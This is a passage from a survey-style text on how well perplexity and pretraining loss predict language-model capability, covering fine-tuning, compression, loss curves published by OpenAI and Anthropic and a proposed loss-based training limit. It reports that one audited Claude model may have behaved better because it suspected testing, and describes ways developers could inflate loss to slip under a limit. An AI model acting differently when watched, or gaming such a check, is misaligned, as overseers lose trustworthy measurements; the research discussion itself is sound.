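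Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which lower loss went with worse results on real text. They compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model improved until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the copy from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the answers, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Its results were similar to those of a copy from 1.5 trillion tokens, although the team had chosen the best fine-tuning settings for each copy separately.

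"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" uses the term catastrophic overtraining for cases where longer pretraining makes a model perform worse after fine-tuning. It attributes this to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more a given change to its weights damages what it has learned. To test this, the researchers trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The damage grew steadily with the number of training tokens. Perplexity after the noise fell at first, because the base model improved faster than the damage grew, then rose when the damage began to grow faster.

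The paper also derives this pattern for a simplified linear network with d inputs and outputs, which learns the features of its task one by one, from strongest to weakest. If σ is the strength of the next feature and γ² is the variance of the noise, then learning that feature changes the error of the noisy network by at least

2dγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the extra damage from noise, and the second is the benefit of the feature. If 2dγ² is 0.1, a feature of strength 0.5 can reduce the error by up to 0.20, but one of strength 0.05 increases it by at least 0.0025. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², further training makes the noisy network worse.

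Springer and colleagues did not see the drop in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned the small models on six tasks, using the learning rate (the size of each update) that worked best for each task. Longer pretraining eventually worsened results on the fine-tuning task for two of the six, and worsened perplexity on general web text for four. Smaller updates could delay the damage, but the model then learned the new task less well.

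Springer and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that longer training helps, because that finding concerns training after the loss had converged, which rarely happens with text from the web.

#### The learning rate as an alternative explanation

Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining to lower the loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, reproduced the growing damage in several small models but think the reduction in learning rate is the main cause. In the simplest form of training, a learning rate of η is stable only while the sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) stays below about 2/η. A smaller learning rate therefore lets the model settle into a sharper minimum.

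Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and reduced it at the end. The model's sharpness hardly changed during the constant phase, then rose steeply when the learning rate fell. The amount it forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same time. They also found that models fine-tuned with smaller updates forgot less, even when they fitted the fine-tuning examples equally well. They say they cannot strictly claim that the falling learning rate causes the sharpness.

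This account may be incomplete. Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero for every model in their small-model experiments, yet the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. Longer runs include more steps at low learning rates, which might explain part of this. Springer and colleagues also found that large changes to the weights raised the loss much more than predicted from the curvature, so sharpness alone does not explain the damage.

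The effect of long pretraining also depends on how the model is moved to fine-tuning. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), OLMo-1B suffered less from long pretraining when the researchers switched gradually to the fine-tuning objective or kept mixing in some pretraining text. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable under fine-tuning, which partly supports the original finding.

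#### Better results from a higher loss

If a falling learning rate makes models fragile, keeping it constant should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives three of their 8-billion-parameter models. Each figure is the difference from the best model with a falling learning rate in that column:

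| Learning rate after warm-up | Pretraining loss | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +0.127 | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Constant, then falling to zero | +0.014 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Falling steadily to zero | 0.000 | −1.8 | 0.0 |

The model trained with a constant learning rate was the best after fine-tuning, even though its loss was 0.127 higher, which means a perplexity 13.5% higher. It also beat the model with the lowest loss by a point before fine-tuning. The ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models also reversed after fine-tuning, by 0.3 points in the main experiment and 0.7 points after training on 2 trillion tokens. Sharper models tended to do worse after fine-tuning, but the correlation (−0.71) is based on only a few models.

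Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* by changing weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With the usual value of 0.1, a 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.609. With values of 0.3 and 1.0, the loss rose to 2.621 and 2.706, but both models did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. They still found that lower loss tended to go with better results, though with at most ten models in each group. They add that for very large models or very long training, a lower loss may help more than being easier to fine-tune.

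Most of these gaps are between 1 and 3 points, about as large as the reversals between deep and wide models. They matter to a developer choosing how to train a model of a given size, but much less to someone comparing a small model with a large one. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, so they don't show whether the same reversals would remain after the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

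### Perplexity as a check on compressed models

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Both save memory and can make a model faster. Developers commonly check the compressed model by measuring its perplexity on a standard text such as WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, tested this check on financial tasks. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and measured its accuracy at classification, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and at answering questions, most of which involve calculations from financial reports:

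| Version | Method | WikiText perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 bits | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 8 bits | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 4 bits | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 4 bits | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 4 bits | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | half the weights removed | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | half the weights removed | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

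Perplexity ranks the six compressed models in the same order as their classification scores. For numerical questions, it orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, and both errors involve GPTQ. GPTQ has better perplexity than AWQ but scores 3.8 points lower, and it does worse on all four sets of questions. It also has better perplexity than RTN but scores 0.4 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

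The choice of text may explain much of GPTQ's misleading score. Most compression methods use a sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to change the weights. In this comparison, both the calibration data and the perplexity test came from WikiText. GPTQ uses the sample to decide how to round the weights, whereas AWQ uses it only to set scaling factors, so GPTQ may have preserved the model's predictions on Wikipedia articles at the expense of other text. When Ye and colleagues calibrated with examples of financial tasks instead, GPTQ's average on numerical questions rose to about 60.2 and AWQ's fell to about 60.0, which removed the gap.

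A single perplexity score also cannot show which ability a model has lost. Pruning with Wanda lowered scores by 18.9 points on classification and 40.8 on numerical questions. Part of this difference may come from how the tests were run. For classification, the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible labels, but for numerical questions the model had to write out an answer. The most damaged pruned model reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on about 45% of the questions, usually because it was repeating itself or had drifted off topic. The original models reached the limit on fewer than 4%. Perplexity does not measure this kind of failure because the model always predicts the next token from the correct preceding text.

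Other studies have also found that compression harms some general tasks more than others. In *UniComp* (2026), removing half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with the pruning method Wanda reduced its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.8 to 19.5. Its score on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell only from 79.1 to 68.2. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) summarises results from an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, in which removing 25% to 30% of the weights hardly changed perplexity but significantly harmed performance on tasks that require factual knowledge.

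How well perplexity predicts accuracy depends on the task. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between perplexity and accuracy on HellaSwag, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper's explanation matches the one for speech recognisers: compression can lower the probabilities of all the answers alike, which leaves the model's choice unchanged, or affect only some of them, which can change it.

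Perplexity can also exaggerate the damage from compression. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether heavily quantised models retained knowledge of what rare words mean. One version of Qwen2.5-7B largely kept this knowledge even though its perplexity had risen by 44.7%, from 7.71 to 11.16. Perplexity did clearly identify the versions too damaged to use.

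## Pretraining loss and benchmark scores compared across models

The experiments on fine-tuning and compression changed one part of a model's development at a time. Other researchers have recorded the pretraining loss and benchmark scores of many models and measured how closely the two correlate. These comparisons provide the strongest evidence for perplexity as a proxy for usefulness, although much of that evidence holds only under certain conditions.

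### Compression and average scores

A language model can be used to compress text. An encoding program can store each token in about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model gave it, so a model with lower loss produces smaller files. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks, using 31 public base models from many organisations, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

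The models had different tokenisers, so the team measured compression in bits per character. They compared it with scores on 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. They measured compression on web pages for the first area, Python code for the second and mathematics papers for the third. The team collected this text recently, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

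In each area, bits per character had a nearly linear relationship with the average benchmark score across models from different developers, with a correlation of about −0.95. This suggests that perplexity can be used to compare models from different families if researchers convert it to a common unit and choose test text that resembles the task.

Even with a correlation of −0.95, loss can misrank similar models. Loss accounts for about 90% of the variance in scores, so if the scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, predictions from loss will typically be off by 3.7 points. This error is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but larger than most of the differences between the fine-tuned models in the previous section. Averaging over several benchmarks also hides the differences between them.

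### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Many studies relate benchmark scores to a model's size or to the computation used to train it. Loss has an advantage over both, because it combines the effects of model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law of 2022 estimates the loss of a model with p parameters trained on d tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/p^0.34 + 410.7/d^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 both for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens and for one with 3 billion parameters trained on about 82 billion tokens. If benchmark scores depend only on loss, the two models should score equally well.

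Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text with the same tokeniser and general design. They then tested both the finished base models and copies saved during training on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

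On some tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On others, including MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school math problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved quickly. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability as one that appears only once the loss falls below a certain level.

A common objection to such thresholds is that strict scoring can create them. Suppose a model must get five steps right to solve a problem. If its chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 90%, its chance of solving the problem rises from 3% to 33% and then to 59%, so steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden jump in the score. To check this, Du and colleagues also scored the multiple-choice questions with measures that vary smoothly, such as the probability of the correct option. The models still made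 no progress until their loss fell below about 2.2. This may be partly because the smooth measures also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokeniser. OpenAI measured its own models' loss on computer code and with different tokens, so its figures, which start at about 0.99, do not show that GPT-3.5 was far past the threshold.

### The effect of the training data

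Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which of these conditions are necessary. They compared a model's loss on ordinary text with its loss on the text of benchmark questions and answers. For models trained on the same data, the two are related by a curve of this form:

loss on the task = K × (loss on ordinary text − E₁)^κ + E₂

Researchers estimate the constants K, κ, E₁ and E₂ from a group of models. Changing the size of the models or the training settings moved the models along the curve but hardly changed the curve itself. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, which works quite differently, had little effect. Changing the training data, however, produced a different curve.

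Models learn different things from different texts. A model trained on web pages selected for their educational value may do better on science questions than one trained on a general sample of the web, even if both predict a third collection of text equally well. A single loss averages over topics on which the models have different strengths.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, claim that when training data is fixed, models of the same perplexity "obtain the same capabilities", even when nobody knows in advance what those capabilities will be. They call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence". The paper mostly assumes this rather than testing it, and uses it to argue that researchers can compare designs with little computation by using small models. If one design reaches every level of loss with less computation than another, and equal loss means equal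 ability, then it also reaches every ability with less computation.

Their example is the position of a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers within a manageable range. These layers came after each main step in the original transformer (post-norm) and before it in later ones (pre-norm). The researchers trained models of both kinds with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, trying at least 128 combinations of training settings for each. They then plotted accuracy on several easy benchmarks against loss. Both kinds followed the same trend, so loss was a fair basis for comparing them.

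The check is limited because only easy tests, such as the simpler ARC science questions, can distinguish models of these sizes. On harder tests, the models would all be guessing. The result also seems to conflict with that of Tay and colleagues, whose deep models beat wide models that had lower loss. However, Tay and colleagues fine-tuned their models before testing them, while this check used base models. Models with equal loss could therefore be equally able at the end of pretraining but not after further training.

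*Small-Scale Experiments* also warns that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, the losses did not follow a scaling law. A rough law appeared with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. A researcher who tries only a handful may therefore be comparing how well each design was tuned. Even with careful tuning, projecting the losses to much larger models is risky. Pre-norm was more efficient at the sizes they tested, but whether post-norm overtook it in the projections depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same lowest possible loss.

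The paper limits its advice to changes in the model. If a researcher changes the training data, loss no longer corresponds to ability. This is a serious restriction because choosing better data is one of the main ways developers improve their models.

### Tasks that do not follow the loss

Most of the results so far concern averages or selected tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at individual tasks. They reanalysed another team's published results for 46 tasks and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell.

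The rest did not follow the pattern. On some tasks the models got worse as their loss improved, or got worse before getting better. On others the scores jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a trend or did not change. The choice of validation text used to measure the loss could also change which training corpus looked better for a task.

Loss may still be useful for the other 61% of tasks. The models in the data were fairly small, so some tasks may have been too hard for them. Du and colleagues would expect scores on such a task to stay flat until the loss fell to the task's threshold. But a researcher who has only the flat part of the curve can't tell where the threshold is, or whether there is one.

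The team that produced the original data had found that loss predicted the average error over a set of tasks. The two findings are compatible, because variations on individual tasks partly cancel out in an average. Loss therefore predicts a model's general ability better than its performance on any one task.

### Tokens that depend on distant context

Ordinary perplexity can fail even on average for long documents. Many current models can take in a whole book, and developers want to know whether a model uses information from hundreds of pages back. Most tokens don't require this, because a model can usually predict the next word of a report from the last few sentences.

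Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens and only 50 of them depend on something far back in the text. An improved model lowers the loss on each of those 50 by 3 nats, which makes them about 20 times as probable. The average loss falls by 50 × 3/10,000, or 0.015 nats, and the perplexity by about 1.5%. A slight difference in how well two models predict punctuation could hide this improvement.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed a measure called LongPPL, which averages over only the tokens that depend on distant context. To find them, an evaluator model predicts every token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only the last few thousand tokens. The difference is the token's gain from the long context:

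gain = ln P(token | whole context) − ln P(token | recent context)

LongPPL keeps a token if its gain is above 2 and ln P(token | whole context) is above −2. The token must therefore be at least 7.4 times as probable with the whole context, and its probability must then be at least 0.135. Some invented examples show how the two conditions work:

| Token | Probability with whole context | Probability with recent context | Gain | Kept |
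|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surname last mentioned 40 pages ago | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.5 | yes |
| "the" in a common phrase | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.03 | no |
| A rare spelling mistake | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.6 | no |

The misspelt word has a large gain, but it remains so improbable that its loss would be a poor measure of how well a model uses context. The evaluator chooses the tokens once, and every model's perplexity is measured on the same ones. In the long-document example, if the 50 affected tokens are selected, LongPPL falls by 95%, while perplexity over the whole document falls by 1.5%.

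Fang and colleagues calculated perplexity and LongPPL on long government reports and compared them with the models' scores on LongBench, a set of tests about long documents. LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with the scores, while perplexity had almost none. Both measures use only the probability of the correct text, but LongPPL averages over selected tokens, so perplexity failed here because it included too many irrelevant ones. However, the comparison covered only a small group of models, and selecting the tokens requires an evaluator that can itself use distant context.

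### OpenAI's record of its own models

Academic researchers usually work with small or public models. In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss curve, which made it possible to examine some of the most capable systems. The company has tracked this loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and later models, OpenAI measures loss on code from its own software, which it keeps out of the training data.

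*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. The November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.37, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 0.47.

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in prediction. His main example is mathematics, where OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results at a loss of about 0.76. He expects further major changes at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He therefore proposed that AI developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

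Loss has some practical advantages. It summarises many abilities in one number, and it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

Cotra and colleagues, of the evaluation group METR, got their yearly rates of 0.022 and 0.156 by fitting two straight lines to this curve, with a break in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. A straight line describes the earlier years only roughly, since the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by about 0.08, nearly four years' progress at the slower rate. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. Few people who used both models would call them equally capable. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger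 GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

A change of tokeniser may also partly explain the flat part of the curve. OpenAI introduced a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses do not correct for it. If the new tokeniser cut the same code into 3% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.877 per old token. Its improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.03 instead of less than 0.01.

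The philosopher Toby Ord also suggests that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. He adds that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and a study of open models, described below, found that the choice between code and other text made little difference.

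### Gains from reinforcement learning

Anthropic published its own loss curve two weeks later. Kaplan argued in the accompanying post that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the model for good answers.

To show this, he compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on a capability index. The original index, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together, so models can receive comparable scores without all taking the same tests. Anthropic has its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the notes page *Epoch AI*.

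The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 listed the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Both have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

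The same thing happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale but index scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. In these cases the models changed a great deal after the loss was measured, so the mismatch does not mean that the loss is a poor measurement of the base model. OpenAI also reports that reasoning in words before answering does not lower a model's perplexity, so perplexity does not reflect the skill that sets o1 and o3 apart.

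#### Separating loss from later progress

The four OpenAI models are too few to show how much loss matters in general. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. They had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text from after the models' training, corrected it for differences in tokeniser, and fitted an equation of this form:

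index = a − b × loss + c × release date

The index here is Epoch AI's public one. The date stands for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, including better reinforcement learning. The fitted equation used both loss and date and accounted for 90% of the variance in the index, so that figure doesn't show how much loss alone would have explained.

Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Two models released 18 months apart whose base models had the same loss would therefore differ by about 10 points. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so roughly half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

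Ivanov calculated the loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, and the choice barely affected the result. This answers part of Ord's concern about code, at least for open models. Restricting the analysis to a single developer changed the estimate more, but the change was within the margins of error. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If developers had to stop improving their base models, they might put more effort into later training, and gains at a fixed loss could speed up.

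OpenAI's recent record also suggests that a given fall in loss does not raise the capability index by a fixed number of points. 机器之心 reports that METR estimates the loss has been falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before since early 2026, but that the capability index has not accelerated as much.

#### What a better base model still contributes

The base model still matters. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and later training as how the model learns to use it. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on Anthropic's index, 27 points above o3, and has a much lower loss. Its reinforcement learning is presumably better too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning.

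A comparison of models with similar later training would be more informative. Kaplan makes one, but it measures behaviour rather than ability. Four recent Claude models went through later training as a group, and an automated audit then scored how often each behaved badly (lower is better). The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to suspect it was being tested, which might have improved its behaviour during the audit.

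### Different scales at different companies

Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's scale, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. Because the scales differ, the threefold difference in loss does not mean that Fable 5.2 is that much better at prediction. Their scores on Anthropic's index are close, at 179.4 and 176.4, but that comparison is not quite fair either, because Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones.

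Pretraining losses are hard to compare across models partly because tokenisers differ. On the day OpenAI published its curve, David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, so their loss per token would make them look closer to a common limit than OpenAI's models. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the tokeniser was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, since measuring loss per byte instead of per token removes the problem.

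But different tokenisers could explain the whole gap between 0.237 and 0.761 only if one produced 3.2 times as many tokens as the other from the same text. Each company also measures loss on its own code, which may be more repetitive or conventional than the other's, and converting the units can't correct for that. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

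Comparing the shapes of the companies' loss curves is reasonable as long as each company keeps its own method fixed. Changing the unit multiplies every loss on a curve by the same factor, so percentage changes stay the same. From Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.237, or 24%. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's fell by 23%. The similarity could be a coincidence, because a 24% fall on one body of code may not represent the same progress as a 23% fall on another. OpenAI's tokeniser also changed between its first and last models.

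Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that an independent group could fairly easily put together a shared test text. Ivanov did much the same for open models. For closed models, the companies would have to run the test themselves or give outsiders access, and the text would have to stay secret to keep it out of the training data.

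### Raising the loss on purpose

When researchers use loss to choose between models, developers have a reason to lower it to look good. Under an agreed limit based on loss, they have a reason to make it look worse than it should, because they could then train a stronger model. Kaplan considers this a second drawback of the measure. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company could worsen it and lose almost no money, whereas to lower a general capability score it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

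Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this at once, but a milder version might be harder to spot. Suppose one token in every 1,000 belongs to a group the developer has no use for, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each would have a loss of 20.7 nats, and together they would raise the average loss by about 0.02 nats. That would cancel out almost a year of OpenAI's progress at the rate before 2026.

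A developer could also raise the loss through more ordinary choices. Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding training objectives, and testing on text in a format the model has rarely seen. The earlier experiments with a constant learning rate and with Qwen2's end mark show that such choices can raise the loss considerably without making a model less useful.

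A developer may have good reasons to use a constant learning rate, so it would be hard to decide what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about models trained to predict several tokens at once or to fill in hidden ones. They suggest that auditors read the training code and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities not reflected in its loss. Manheim agrees that a developer could easily sabotage the loss on a given text, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

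Kaplan's third drawback is that developers would probably respond to a limit on pretraining alone by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues suspect that existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, but they still support a limit on loss as one measure among several. Pachocki had himself listed as a problem that his proposal ignores later training. He also noted that companies are hard to compare, that the lowest possible loss is unknown, and that a given loss is not directly linked to any particular test of danger.

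### Models from one family

Loss seems to rank models from a single company well. 机器之心's figures include both loss and index for ten Claude models, three of them unreleased. Of the 45 possible pairs, 41 have the same order by loss as by index. Three pairs are tied on loss because three Sonnet models all have a loss of 0.279. The remaining pair is reversed, but its losses differ by only 0.005.

However, ranking the same models by release month also puts 41 of the 45 pairs in the right order. Anthropic improved its base models and its later training over the same period, so the Claude record can't show how much of the increase in ability came from lower loss.

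The controlled comparisons are better evidence. Du and colleagues trained their models on the same text with the same tokeniser and tested them without reinforcement learning, and the models' scores depended closely on their loss. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities, though Huang and colleagues found that averages over several benchmarks still followed loss well. After reinforcement learning, even models from the same company with equal losses can differ by more than 20 index points. Loss is therefore a much better guide for choosing between base models of one family than between finished systems from different developers.

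## Measures that compare the true text with competing text

By the late 1990s, speech researchers had seen enough models with low perplexity produce poor transcripts to look for a substitute. They wanted a measure that took as little computation as perplexity but also accounted for the words a recogniser might output by mistake.

Ueberla illustrated the aim with a vocabulary of four words. Suppose the speaker says "bar", which the recogniser easily confuses with "are", and two language models give these probabilities:

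| Model | are | bar | cookie | dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Model 1 has the lower perplexity on this word, 3.3 against 5. But it gives "are" a higher probability than "bar", so a recogniser using it is more likely to get the word wrong.

### Ratios between words that sound alike

Ueberla's own proposal, the probability ratio measure, compares the correct word w with each similar-sounding word v. In a bigram model, swapping one for the other changes two probabilities, that of the word itself and that of the word after it:

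ratio = [P(w | previous) × P(next | w)] / [P(v | previous) × P(next | v)] × similarity(w, v)

The measure combines these ratios over all similar-sounding words and all positions in the text. Without the next word and the similarity factor, the ratio of "bar" to "are" is 0.75 for model 1 and 2 for model 2, so model 2 scores better.

Ueberla tested the new measure on a task with a vocabulary of about 500 words, using 20 similar words for each correct one. Across 30 utterances, recognition accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.42 with perplexity and 0.50 with the new measure. With so few utterances, the difference in strength between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The test also compared utterances rather than language models.

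*Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* proposed using the acoustic model itself to decide which competitors matter. Its measure scores the probability of the correct words W given the recording A:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / Σ P(A | V) × P(V), over all candidate transcripts V

Models X and Y, discussed earlier, had the same perplexity on "I will be back soonish" but assigned very different probabilities to "I will be bassoon dish". If those are the only candidates and the recording fits both equally well, this formula gives the correct sentence a probability of 99% with model X and 9% with model Y. But the measure requires recordings and an acoustic model, so it is no longer as easy to compute as perplexity.

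### Artificial lattices

Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998) built over thirty language models to look for a better measure than perplexity. Perplexity predicted word error rate very well among n-gram models trained on text from the same domain as the test, but less well among other types of model. Chen and his colleagues tried two kinds of replacement. Ito and Kohda later reviewed both in *A Metric Based on Likelihood Difference for n-gram Language Model Evaluation* (2002).

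One of them, M-ref, estimates from recognition results how often a recogniser gets a word right when the language model gives it a certain probability. The chance of an error follows a curve when plotted against the negative log-probability. If it followed a straight line, the average error would depend only on perplexity. Suppose that the recogniser misses 5% of words with a probability of 0.1, 10% of those with 0.01 and 30% of those with 0.001. A model that gives two words 0.01 each and a model that gives them 0.1 and 0.001 both have a perplexity of 100, but the first has an expected error rate of 10% and the second 17.5%.

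M-ref still uses only the probability of the correct word. A variant uses ratios to that probability instead, which brings in the competitors.

The other approach imitates a recogniser. A lattice is a graph of competing transcripts in which each path is one candidate. Recognisers produce lattices from recordings, but Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld generated artificial ones from text. For "I will be back soonish", a small lattice might have "I will" or "I'll" at the start and "back soonish" or "bassoon dish" at the end, making four candidates. If using the language model results in "I will be bassoon dish", two of the five words are wrong and the artificial word error rate is 40%.

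Both approaches correlated better than perplexity with actual word error rates for models that used text from outside the domain. But models with the same score on a new measure could still differ by more than a point in actual word error rate, and researchers often treated an improvement of half a point as significant. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld therefore concluded that only real recognition experiments were accurate enough.

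Ito and Kohda accepted part of this argument but thought a measure based on text alone was still necessary. A developer who mixes several language models has to choose a weight for each. Ito and colleagues had pointed out in 1999 that finding good weights without such a measure could require thousands of recognition experiments.

#### Learning a recogniser's mistakes

An artificial lattice is only as realistic as its competitors. In *Estimating Speech Recognition Error Rate without Acoustic Test Data* (2003), Deng, Mahajan and Acero learned the competitors from a recogniser's mistakes. They ran the recogniser on recordings left out of its training and aligned the speech sounds of its output with those of the correct transcripts. This gave them rules for how sounds change, each with a probability. In their example, the break between "way" and "to" disappears 18% of the time, so "way to" can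 turn into "wait" or "weight". They then applied the rules to new text and used a dictionary and a language model to turn the altered sounds back into words.

Their goal was to predict how well a recogniser would do on a new task, but they also tested three language models on air travel enquiries. The last two columns differ only in the language model that the recogniser used while they were collecting its mistakes:

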